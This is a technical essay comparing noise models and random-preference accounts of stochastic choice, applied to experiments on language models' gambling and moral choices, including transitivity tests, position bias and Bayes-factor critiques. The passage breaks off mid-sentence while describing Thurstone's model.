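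In the noise model, the value gap between A and C is 1 − α times the gap between A and B, and the gap between C and B is α times it. With an even mixture, each is half the gap between A and B. The table shows the case where A's value exceeds B's by 2 on the logit scale and the errors are independent Gumbel draws.

| Choice | Noise model | Random preference |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
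| A over C | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| C over B | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| A from all three | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| C from all three | 0.24 | 0 |
| B from all three | 0.09 | 0.12 |

A tremble barely affects this comparison. With a tremble rate of 2.8%, random preference predicts that the chooser will take C from the full menu just under 1% of the time.

The two accounts' predictions differ more when the mixture is uneven. If C gives A with probability 90%, the noise model predicts that A will be chosen over C only 55% of the time, because the two are nearly the same. Random preference still predicts 88%, and would do so even if C gave A with probability 99%. That is hard to believe of a person, who would probably not notice the difference between A and C.

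### Which kinds of noise does the test rule out?

C gets a 24% share in the noise model because it has an independent error, which is sometimes large enough to lift it above both A and B. If C's error were always the average of A's and B's errors, its total would lie between theirs, and the noise model would match random preference exactly. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* points out that random expected utility is also a model with additive errors, in which the error on a chance p of winning an amount is p times the error on the amount itself. The mixture test is therefore evidence about whether the errors are independent.

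The test also can't separate random preference from Blavatskyy's revised noise, at least when options are offered in pairs. Replacing B with the even mixture C halves the advantages of both options and leaves their ratio unchanged, so A is chosen over C exactly as often as over B. Blavatskyy's formula covers only pairs, so a researcher would have to extend it before applying it to the three-option menu. Wilcox's contextual utility behaves like fixed noise here, because all three pairs have the same best and worst prizes.

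### The four conditions for random expected utility

Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem in *Random expected utility* gives an exact test for choices among lotteries. A distribution over expected-utility functions can produce the choices if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** the choices satisfy regularity, the condition described earlier for larger menus.
- **Mixture continuity:** the choice probabilities shift without jumps as one menu gradually blends into another.
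- **Linearity:** mixing every lottery on the menu with the same extra lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
- **Extremeness:** the chooser never takes a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu.

Extremeness follows because the mixture's expected utility is an average of the two lotteries' expected utilities. Whatever utility function the chooser draws, at least one of the two lotteries is therefore at least as good as the mixture. Logit noise always violates extremeness because it gives every option, including the mixture, a positive probability of being chosen.

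Independent noise also violates linearity. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* gives an example in which $10 has a utility of 8, $30 has a utility of 12, and each lottery's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A 90% chance of $30 has an expected utility of 10.8, which is 2.8 more than a sure $10. The two errors can differ by at most 2, so the chooser never takes the $10. Mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing leaves a 25% chance of $10 and a 22.5% chance of $30. The gap shrinks to 0.7, and the chooser takes the option with the lower expected utility 21% of the time.

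Researchers began testing stochastic models on choices among wagers at about the time they first combined these models with expected utility. *An Experimental Study of Some Stochastic Models for Wagers* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974) reprints an experiment from 1963 that used a test procedure from Becker and DeGroot's theoretical paper with Marschak, also from 1963.

### Why people might choose the mixture

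Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho reported in 1994 that people violate betweenness systematically. A simple test for violations offers one choice between A and C and another between C and B. Someone who satisfies betweenness and chooses without randomness will take C exactly once. Taking C both times looks like a taste for mixtures, and never taking it looks like a distaste for them.

Blavatskyy argued in 2006 that random errors could produce such violations. Suppose C gives A with probability 75%, and A again leads B by 2. The gaps are then 0.5 between A and C and 1.5 between C and B. Under the noise model, the chooser takes C over both A and B in 31% of cases and over neither in 11%. This looks like a taste for mixtures, even though the underlying valuation satisfies expected utility. If C gives A with probability 25%, the same noise produces an apparent distaste for them.

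Under random preference with betweenness, taking C both times is as common as never taking it. If the chooser draws a new ordering for each question, each pattern occurs in 10.5% of cases, whatever the proportions of the mixture. If the chooser uses one ordering for both questions, neither pattern occurs.

An even mixture helps with this problem, because the noise model then also predicts that the two violations will be equally common, at about 20% each. Under both accounts, the probability of choosing the mixture C over A and the probability of choosing C over B add up to 1. If the language model chooses C more than half the time in each pairing, neither expected utility with symmetric noise nor random expected utility can explain it.

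Orderings that violate betweenness could explain it. Rank-dependent theory allows such orderings. Take a chooser who treats a probability p as if it were √p, and who values both the gamble and the $40 at 0.71 on a scale where $100 is worth 1. The even mixture is then worth

√0.75 × 0.71 + √0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.76,

which is more than either. A chooser who squares probabilities instead would value the mixture below both lotteries when those two are equally good.

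This matters because random preference fit people's choices best in the 2002 analysis when its orderings were rank-dependent. If some of a chooser's orderings favor mixtures, the chooser may take C often even without noise. A 24% share for C is therefore evidence against random *expected utility*, but not necessarily against random preference.

### Randomizing on purpose

People may also vary their answers because they like to randomize. Suppose someone would rather have the even mixture C than either A or B. If the menu contains only A and B, they can create C by choosing between them at random. Their choices split evenly, but they have one fixed preference ordering and make no errors. When C is on the menu, they take it every time. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues developed a formal model of this behavior in 2019, in which the chooser picks their favorite randomization over the menu.

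Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, looked for deliberate randomization by asking subjects the same questions several times. Some repeats were far apart, as in earlier experiments, while others came one after another, and subjects knew in advance that the question would repeat. A large majority of subjects varied their answers in both cases. Forgetting is unlikely to explain why they varied their answers to consecutive repeats, since they had just answered the question and knew it was the same one. Their preferences may have changed quickly, or they may have made a mistake, but deliberate randomization seems a more natural explanation.

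Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave subjects twenty copies of the same choice at once. A sizable fraction mixed their answers in every kind of task, including games and individual decisions, and people who mixed in one kind of task tended to mix in the others. Some mixed even when one option dominated the other. A taste for mixtures can't easily explain this, because each choice of the dominated option makes the overall result worse. An intervention changed how much some of these subjects mixed, which suggests that they misunderstood what mixing would achieve. Agranov and her coauthors conclude that most preference-based models can't account for their results.

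A language model that receives each copy in a fresh conversation can't coordinate its answers in this way. It could if a single prompt contained all twenty copies, so putting them in one prompt may produce different choice rates from the usual design.

### Scaling down both chances of winning

The common ratio test applies the same idea to a pair of lotteries whose chances of winning are reduced in the same proportion. The best-known example comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. In one problem, subjects chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure 3,000. In another, both chances were divided by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

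Call the original options A and B and the scaled options A′ and B′. If scaling multiplies both chances of winning by s, and winning nothing has a utility of zero, then

V(A′) − V(B′) = s × (V(A) − V(B)).

Under random expected utility, every utility function drawn that ranks A above B also ranks A′ above B′, so the choice probability stays the same. In the noise model, the utility gap shrinks while the errors stay the same size, so the choice probability moves toward one half. If a logit gap of 2 shrinks to a quarter of its size, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62. It can never cross one half, because multiplying the gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

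Noise can therefore explain only part of Kahneman and Tversky's result. A logit model that gives 80% in the first problem predicts that 59% of subjects would take the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second, but only 35% did.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* builds two tests on this distinction. The weak test requires p(A,B) and p(A′,B′) to be equal. The strong test requires only that the same option be the majority choice in both problems. A noisy expected-utility chooser fails the weak test unless it is exactly indifferent. It passes the strong test even if the amount of noise differs from pair to pair, because the majority choice depends only on which option has the higher expected utility.

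If a researcher assumes expected utility, only the weak test can separate the accounts. The result favors random preference if the probability stays at 0.88 and noise if it falls to 0.62. Blavatskyy's noise again makes the same prediction as random preference, because scaling leaves the ratio of advantages unchanged.

### Can the two accounts together cross one half?

A crossing rules out expected utility under either account alone, but a combination of the two can produce one. Suppose a chooser draws an expected-utility function before each choice and then adds logit noise. Two thirds of the draws favor A by 2, and one third favor B by 8. The chooser takes A 59% of the time. At a quarter scale, the gaps shrink to 0.5 and 2, and the chooser takes A′ only 45% of the time. Scaling makes choices very noisy when the draw mildly favors A, but leaves them fairly reliable when it strongly favors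 B.

The same thing can happen in a group of people with different tastes, and most common-ratio experiments collect their data from groups. In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues used a broad version of this argument to show that expected utility with flexible noise is compatible with most published results.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* replies that a test this permissive can hardly ever reject expected utility. The paper simulates a chooser who follows prospect theory, with distorted probabilities and added noise. The chooser picks between a sure $12 and a 50% chance of $30, then between a 20% chance of $12 and a 10% chance of $30. The permissive test rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the strong test rejected it in 9,727.

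This is a good reason to prefer the strong test for detecting the common ratio effect, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Under the strong test, a crossing caused by varied preferences and noise together can still count as evidence against expected utility. That combination is quite plausible for a language model, which could adopt an attitude to risk early in its reasoning trace and then make an arithmetic error.

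### How common are crossings in people?

In the 143 experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected for a 2023 review, an average of 67% of subjects chose A and 48% chose A′. Noise would produce a drop in this direction, but the results varied a lot between experiments. According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, a majority chose A but not A′ in 41% of the experiments, and a majority chose A′ but not A in 7%. The weak test would have counted 79% of the experiments as showing the common ratio effect.

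McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice experiments, with 900 participants, gave a different picture. Only 10% showed the usual crossing, and 10% showed the reverse.

The choice of prizes and probabilities may explain much of the difference. The 2026 paper examines 3,645 combinations of small prizes and probabilities for a chooser who follows prospect theory without noise. Only 383 (10.5%) produce a crossing, and in all of them the sure amount is between 80% and 120% of the gamble's expected value. If one option is much better than the other, a modest distortion of probabilities can't change which one the chooser prefers. A researcher who tests a language model on arbitrary lotteries could therefore miss a real violation of expected utility.

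Allais's other classic test, the common consequence test, removes the same chance of the same prize from both options. In its usual form, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both leaves a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Under expected utility, this subtracts the same amount from both values, so the gap between them does not change. Fixed noise and random preference therefore both predict that the choice probability will be the same in the two problems. The test can't separate them, but under either account any change in the probability is evidence against expected utility, even if the probability doesn't cross one half.

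Delays give another version of the common ratio test. A chooser might prefer $100 today to $105 tomorrow, but $105 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If the chooser discounts each day by the same factor, postponing both payments by 30 days shrinks the difference in their values without changing which is worth more, just as scaling down the chances does. Random preference over such choosers therefore predicts the same choice rate after the delay. Noise predicts a rate closer to one half. Neither account alone predicts that the majority choice will switch.

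### Why asking for prices doesn't solve the problem

McGranaghan and colleagues proposed replacing choices with valuations. A researcher first asks what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, then asks what prize would make a 40% chance of winning it as good as a 32% chance of $30. An expected-utility chooser without noise gives the same amount both times. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio effect in their aggregate data when they used this method.

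Noise can bias average valuations too. Suppose utility is the square root of money. The 80% chance of $30 then has a utility of about 4.38, the same as a sure $19.20. Suppose also that an error raises or lowers the utility by 1 with equal probability. Converting back to money means squaring the utility, so the error raises the high answers more than it lowers the low ones, and the average answer rises to $20.20. In the scaled question, the chooser divides the utility by the 40% chance of winning, so the same error becomes 2.5 in either direction and the average answer rises to $25.45.

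Noise alone produces the difference of more than $5, which looks like a common ratio effect. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* proves that an expected-utility chooser with suitable curvature and errors can produce any pair of positive average valuations if the original chance of winning is above one half. McGranaghan and colleagues also acknowledge that averages can be biased.

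Their alternative is to measure how often one valuation exceeds the other. In the example, this happens half the time if the errors are independent, since the utilities vary symmetrically around the same value. But if the errors in the two answers are correlated, the frequency can take any value, depending on how they are correlated, even when each error is symmetric on its own. Random expected utility avoids both problems. Any single draw would give the same answer to both questions, so the answers differ only because of the redraw, and the two sets of valuations have the same distribution.

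### Direction and distance in the lottery triangle

A drawing of the possible lotteries shows why these tests are so closely related. Each lottery that can pay $0, $50 or $100 corresponds to a point in a triangle, with the three sure payments at the corners. The mixtures of two lotteries lie on the straight line between their points.

For any single utility function, expected utility rises at a constant rate in one direction across the triangle, so which of two gambles is better depends only on the direction of the line from one to the other, not on its length or position. This is true of every utility function that might be drawn at random, so under random expected utility the choice probability also depends only on direction. Under fixed noise, it depends on distance as well.

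Replacing B with an even mixture of A and B halves the line from A to B. The common ratio test moves the line and shortens it, and the common consequence test moves it without changing its length. A researcher could use many other pairs of lotteries in the same way, as long as the line joining each pair is parallel to the line from A to B.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, over this triangle. They offered the model two gambles, kept the one it chose and replaced the other with a gamble drawn uniformly at random from the whole triangle. They repeated this for 3,000 choices at temperature 1, with the two gambles in random order and no record of earlier choices in the prompt. A gamble stays until the model rejects it, so the model's choices are concentrated in the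 parts of the triangle it prefers.

The map depends on an assumption about the source of randomness. If π(A) is the height of the map at gamble A, Zhu and colleagues assume that

p(A,B) = π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)).

This is the logit noise model with ln π as the valuation. In this model, every gamble with a positive height has some chance of being chosen over any other, even one that dominates it. If Gemma instead drew orderings that all respect dominance, the sequence could never move from a gamble to one it dominates, and the map would no longer measure how much the model values each gamble.

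If the logit assumption is right, the map's lines of equal height can show whether Gemma follows expected utility, which requires them to be straight and parallel. If they are straight but not parallel, the valuation satisfies betweenness but not expected utility, and if they curve, it violates betweenness. Zhu and colleagues describe the map as having more detailed structure than one they made by asking the model what sure amount was equivalent to each gamble, but they didn't test whether its lines were straight. They also smoothed the map, which could hide or create some curvature.

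The map does seem to capture something about the model's attitude to risk. Zhu and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's internal activations that tracked this attitude. Pushing the activations along that direction changed how often the model took risky options, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 instead of a sure $3,000. Either account could explain this, because the push might change one fixed valuation or make risk-tolerant preference orderings more common.

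The choices used to make the map could be more informative than the map itself. Among pairs of gambles that differ in roughly the same direction, fixed noise predicts more consistent choices when the gambles are farther apart, while random expected utility predicts that distance makes no difference. This comparison would be rough because the 3,000 choices are spread over all directions, but it would not require assuming either account.

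### What independence tests on reasoning models show

Tak and colleagues found that reasoning helps models satisfy the axioms of expected utility. One of the axioms they tested was independence, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which one is better. Independence is the deterministic version of linearity. They asked each model to choose between two lotteries and then between their mixtures with a third, and counted how often the preferred option stayed the same.

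The design mostly hides the difference between noise and random preference. The models always generated the most likely token, so the experiment couldn't detect a fall from 88% to 62%. It is closer to the strong common ratio test, which a chooser with one noisy valuation and a chooser with random expected-utility orderings should both pass. (For a reasoning model it isn't quite the same, because the most likely trace can lead to an answer that would lose a majority vote.)

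The prompts also told the models to maximize their monetary gain, which reduces the influence of a model's own attitude to risk. In the published example, both options give a 33% chance of $10, but the first gives a 67% chance of $30 and the second a 67% chance of $20. The first option dominates the second, so a correct answer shows that the model can identify the better lottery, but is little evidence of how it trades off risk and reward.

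The continuity test used mixtures more directly, having models choose between a sure $20 and a mixture of $30 and $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and a model passed if it switched only once. Without sampling, both accounts predict a single switch, at the point where the mixture becomes the majority choice. If the researchers had sampled at temperature 1, the range of chances over which the models switched would have shown how much their choices varied, but not why they varied.

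In a separate set of choices, Tak and colleagues estimated how a small Qwen3 model weighs probabilities when it reasons before answering. The weighting was close to linear. A model that weighs probabilities linearly should satisfy betweenness, so if this model chose the mixture in a future test, rank-dependent orderings would be a less likely reason. When the prompt told the model to act afraid, however, it gave even high probabilities a low weight. The core theory that suits a language model may therefore change with the prompt, and a researcher would need to check it under the same instructions as the mixture test.

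Neither experiment offered a model two lotteries, A and B, together with their mixture, C. Such a menu would need careful wording because C has more possible outcomes than A or B and takes longer to describe. A researcher could also describe C as a coin flip between A and B, but a model might respond differently to the two descriptions. Offering the options in pairs is safer than offering all three at once, given how much the portfolio models' odds shifted when Buchanan and Foster added a third option.

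## Do language model choices pass the transitivity tests of each account?

Language models mostly fail these tests when researchers examine each set of prompts separately. Wasson and colleagues tested 60 sets of moral choices. Only 13 fitted any mixture of orderings, and 36 fitted a single ranking. An earlier study found that mixtures usually fitted well, but its design would give the same result for a language model that ignored the options.

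### Ten Llama models choose between gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between two gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came from experiments on people, including a 1969 study that Amos Tversky designed to provoke intransitive choices.

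The researchers used five sets of five gambles, with ten pairs in each set. They showed every pair in both orders and in six formats, with the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes with or without a dollar sign. They repeated each question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. The models answered with a single token and could not reason first. For each pair, the researchers pooled the ten answers from one order with the ten from the other.

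Weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of orderings were each tested 300 times, once for every combination of language model, gamble set and format. The mixture was generally the better explanation for all of the ten language models except Llama 3 70B Instruct. But it failed ten times, while weak stochastic transitivity failed only once. All 11 failures came from versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six failures occurred in the format with percentages and dollar signs, so the wording may have mattered as much as the gambles.

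### What the Bayes factor measures

Song and colleagues scored each hypothesis with a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data. The rival hypothesis was always that the ten choice probabilities in a set could take any values.

If every combination of ten probabilities is equally likely before the data are seen, weak stochastic transitivity has about a 12% chance of holding, and the mixture has about a 5% chance. The Bayes factor for each hypothesis is its probability after the data divided by this initial probability.

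The 12% is the share of possible patterns of majority winners that contain no cycle. Five gambles form ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible patterns. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) note in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* that 904 of these contain a cycle. The other 120 (11.7%) are the possible rankings of the five gambles.

A more restrictive hypothesis can reach a higher Bayes factor. Because the share after the data can't exceed 100%, the factor can be at most 1/0.05 = 20 for the mixture and 1/0.117 ≈ 8.5 for weak stochastic transitivity. Song and colleagues treated a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for a hypothesis and a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. The mixture therefore failed only if its share after the data was below 1.6%.

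### How to pass without reading the gambles

Suppose a language model answers by flipping a coin and chooses each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20. For any three gambles, the triangle inequality limits p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) to between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.5, midway between the limits. With 20 answers per pair, about 95% of the probability ends up in the mixture region, and the Bayes factor is about 19.

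The same answers are no evidence for or against weak stochastic transitivity. The model could favor either option in each pair, so all 1,024 patterns of winners remain equally likely. The share that satisfies the rule stays at 11.7%, so the Bayes factor is 1.

The mixture therefore wins easily, with almost the highest possible score, even though the chooser has no preferences. The statistics are correct, because drawing each of the 120 rankings equally often would produce the same choice probabilities as coin-flipping. But this means that a good fit of this kind is not evidence that the language model ranks anything.

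A model that always picks the first gamble looks the same after pooling, because it picks A in the ten answers where A comes first and B in the other ten. Milder position bias has a similar effect. If a model picks the first gamble 95% of the time when that gamble is better and 90% of the time when it is worse, it chooses the better gamble in only 52.5% of the pooled answers.

The seeds may make this problem worse. Song and colleagues reset the random seed before every question and used the same list of seeds throughout. If a seed always reproduces the same random draw, a language model that ignores the gambles will give the same label in both orders. It will then choose each gamble once per seed, or exactly 10 times out of 20, whereas the count from real coin flips would vary around 10.

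These are inferences from the design, and we can't confirm them from the published totals, which combine the two orders. But position bias probably explains at least some of the results. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found strong position bias and poor transitivity in leading language models of the time. Most of the models Buchanan and Foster tested also showed strong position bias when the two portfolios were identical. With separate counts for the two orders, we could tell how much of the mixture's success came from position.

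A perfectly consistent chooser would get the opposite result. If a language model followed one ranking in all 20 answers for every pair, the Bayes factor would be about 8.5 for weak stochastic transitivity and below about 7.4 for the mixture. The mixture's factor would be lower because 20 identical answers don't prove that the true rate is 100%, and many combinations of rates slightly below 100% are incompatible with any mixture. More than 60% of the posterior probability would lie outside the mixture region.

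Which hypothesis scores better therefore depends a lot on how decisive the answers are. This may be why Llama 3 70B Instruct, the largest of the newer instruction-tuned models, was the only exception.

Position bias could also explain some of the mixture's failures. Suppose a language model always chooses A over B and B over C, but picks whichever gamble comes first when choosing between A and C. The pooled rates are 100%, 100% and 50%. These satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, because 1 + 1 − 0.5 is 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.

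### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues, including all three researchers from the Llama study, kept the two orders separate. They asked five language models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For example, one pair compared a boy throwing rocks at cows with a former US general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product.

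Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers took the situations from an existing collection, sorted them into six blocks from severe to mild, and presented each block in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each language model. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the first token, which avoids sampling error. They turned reasoning off for all five models.

The table shows how many of the 12 sets passed each of three tests. The first, weak stochastic transitivity, requires one ranking that the language model follows at least half the time on every pair. The second raises that threshold to 90%. The third requires that some set of weights on the 5,040 possible rankings reproduce all 21 probabilities.

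| Language model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The majority choices produced a ranking in 60% of sets, far more than the 0.24% expected if a coin flip decided the majority winner of each pair.

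All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single ranking. None contains a majority cycle, which a mixture can produce but a single noisy scale can't. So even these sets give no particular reason to believe that the choices come from several orderings.

The rankings also depended heavily on which situation came first. Reversing the order changed either the ranking or the cycles that prevented a ranking in 26 of the 30 combinations of language model and block. GPT-5.2 was stable in three of its six blocks, DeepSeek in one, and the other three models in none.

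Some rankings almost reversed. In the fifth block, Gemini ranked the violations from worst to least bad as physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority and loyalty. When the situations were reversed, it ranked them as loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity and physical care, which is the opposite order except that emotional care and liberty are swapped. Both sets of choices pass the first test.

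Position bias can produce this result. If the prompts follow a fixed sequence of principles, with the earlier principle always shown as the first situation, a language model that always answers "1" will appear to rank the principles in that sequence with complete certainty. Reversing the prompts will then reverse the ranking. Even if the prompts weren't laid out this way, a near-reversal can't reflect a stable view about which violation is worse. Some of the 36 passes are therefore weaker evidence of a moral ranking than they look.

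### What the 47 failures rule out

A model with independent noise is a special case of a mixture of orderings, so neither account fits the 47 sets that fail the mixture test. Fixed values for the seven principles plus independent errors can't produce these choices, whatever the size or shape of the errors. Adding a tremble doesn't help either account.

This argument doesn't fully cover noise models like Hey and Orme's, which attach the error to a pair of options. But 24 of the 60 sets contain majority cycles, which rule out these models too if the errors are symmetric.

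The other 23 failures are harder to interpret. In these sets, the majority choices follow one ranking, but the probabilities are inconsistent. For example, a language model might strongly favor A over B and B over C, but favor A over C only slightly. Noise that varies freely from pair to pair can explain this, but it can also explain any other set of probabilities in which the higher-ranked option wins at least half the time.

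Strong stochastic transitivity can be used to separate the two accounts because one noisy scale must satisfy it but a mixture can violate it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on choices that included Moral Machine dilemmas.

Both transitivity studies looked only at answers given without reasoning. Reasoning helped models satisfy transitivity and other axioms in Tak and colleagues' tests, so it might turn some of the 47 failures into passes. But if a model passes because it has become more consistent, that is no reason to favor the random preference account over random utility.

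### How strict is the mixture test near certainty?

A language model can fail the mixture test while almost always choosing according to a single ranking. Suppose it chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time. These rates violate the triangle inequality because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is 1.03, which is above the limit of 1.

Any ordering that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. Each of those happens in only 1% of draws, so C can be above A in at most 2%. The language model chooses C over A 5% of the time, so no mixture of orderings can produce its choices.

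Most people would call this chooser consistent, since it departs from its ranking at most 5% of the time. Such failures seem common among decisive choices. Of the eight sets that follow one ranking at least 90% of the time, four fail the mixture test. Seven principles form 35 groups of three, so there are many chances to fail. The test also makes no allowance for sampling error, because the probabilities come straight from the language model.

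However, a small difference in probability can correspond to a large one in logits. If a language model chooses A over B 99% of the time, and B over C 99% of the time, the logit gap for each pair is 4.6. If the three options had fixed logit values, the gap between A and C would be 9.2, but choosing A over C 95% of the time implies a gap of only 2.9. This inconsistency hardly affects what the model chooses, but it is a serious problem for the idea that the logits measure fixed utilities.

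A pass or a fail doesn't show how far the choices are from the nearest mixture. Wasson and colleagues published all 60 sets of probabilities, so other researchers could calculate this distance and see whether the failures are closer to this example or to a real cycle.

### Averages can create order

Researchers who study moral choices often average a language model's answers over many prompts. Wasson and colleagues also averaged their 12 probabilities for each pair of principles and repeated the tests.

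After averaging, four of the five language models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets had. The four models gave nearly identical rankings, placing physical care first and loyalty last, as did most people in an earlier study. But for DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, and for GPT-5.2 it matched the ranking in only one of the six blocks.

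If two sets of probabilities each fit a mixture, their average does too, because the chooser could use each mixture half the time. But the average can also fit a mixture when neither set does. Suppose a language model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A when it sees the options in one order, and makes the opposite choices when it sees them in the other. Neither set fits a mixture, but their average is 50% for every pair, the same as if the model chose by flipping a coin.

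Averaging two sets of choices can also produce a majority cycle when each set on its own fits a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which, in one set, x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 60% and x beats z 90%. In the other set, the rates are 20%, 90% and 0%. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so the majority favors x over y, y over z and z over x.

These examples matter for the Llama results because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before testing. Keeping the orders separate doesn't solve the problem either, since each set then contains the full position bias. Buchanan and Foster's correction averages logits instead of probabilities. In the earlier example, where a language model picks the first gamble 95% of the time when it is better and 90% when it is worse, their method gives a rate of 59% for the better gamble instead of 52.5%. This preserves more of the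 preference, but it assumes that position adds the same amount to the logit gap in both orders.

### Do people do better?

People rarely fail the mixture test, but they take an easier version of it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, gave 18 students three sets of five gambles and presented every pair 20 times. Two sets had cash prizes, and one had prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. Only two of the 54 data sets violated the mixture by a statistically significant margin, and both came from the same person. In the researchers' 2010 analysis of the same data, three sets significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, and 34 fitted both hypotheses so well that no statistical test was needed.

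The Llama experiment is the closer comparison with the human data, because it also used five gambles and 20 answers per pair. The mixture failed in 3% of the Llama tests and 4% of the human data sets, though the two studies used different criteria for failure. The test applied to the moral choices was much stricter. A person with true rates of 99%, 99% and 95% would typically give 20, 20 and 19 consistent answers out of 20, and nobody would reject a mixture on that basis. If researchers could read a person's choice probabilities as directly as a language model's, the mixture might often fail for people too.

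Coin-flipping is a concern with people as well. To discourage it, Regenwetter and colleagues mixed in distractor questions, some of which had one gamble that was much better than the other. They also simulated 1,000 choosers who did not fit a mixture, and their test correctly rejected about 77% of them. But the test still can't identify a coin-flipper, because a coin-flipper's choices do fit a mixture.

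One student in their results may be an example. Five gambles form ten groups of three, so 20 rounds of answers contain 200 groups. If someone flips a coin for every answer, about a quarter of these groups, or 50, will be cycles. The student's answers to the second cash set contained 49 cycles and still fitted the mixture perfectly. The student may have had many changing preferences or none at all.

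### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that pairwise choice rates are the wrong data for this question, because they don't show which answers were given together. Suppose someone chooses between each pair of A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite choices. Every round is a cycle, but the rates for A over B, B over C and A over C are 66%, 66% and 34%, which satisfy the triangle inequality because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 is 0.98, which is below 1.

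Someone who alternated between the orderings ABC, CAB and BCA would have almost the same rates but would never make a cycle within a single round. The two people differ only in which answers they give together in the same round.

Regenwetter and colleagues disagree with Birnbaum partly about how long a preference lasts. They assumed that each answer was independent of the others, as if the person drew a new ordering for every question. In the model Birnbaum prefers, preferences stay fixed within a round but can change between rounds, and they can be intransitive. Independent errors make some answers differ from those preferences. A researcher can estimate the error rate by asking the same question twice in one round. For example, if the two answers differ 18% of the time, the error rate is about 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

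Birnbaum also found signs that the students' answers were not independent. For 15 of the 18, answers from rounds close together were more alike than answers from rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the original analysis. They argued that statistical tests Birnbaum had since proposed had unknown false-alarm rates, and that the students' answers passed an established test of independence.

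The objection to pairwise rates doesn't depend on who is right about the students. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020* describes simulations in which neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality could reliably show whether transitive or intransitive preferences had produced the data. Birnbaum still agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that there is very little evidence of intransitive preferences in people.

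Part of this dispute doesn't apply to language models, because their answers are independent and can't drift if every question starts a fresh conversation with new random draws. But then the answers can't be grouped into rounds, because nothing connects an answer about A and B to an answer about B and C. Passing the mixture test shows that some set of orderings could have produced the choice rates, but not that the language model followed an ordering in any of its answers.

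## Does a mixture of orderings predict language model choices better than one noisy scale?

A mixture often predicts better than a scale on which every option is equally noisy. Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young compared the two on seven language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They did not test a scale on which some options are noisier than others, although an earlier and larger study of language models' preferences had used one. A single scale with unequal noise might therefore predict the choices just as well.

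### One scale for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. For each pair they tested, they collected 20 answers, ten for each order of the two outcomes, and the language model could reply only with A or B.

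They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model. Every outcome o has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean μ(o) and its own variance σ²(o), and the draws are independent. The chance of choosing x over y is

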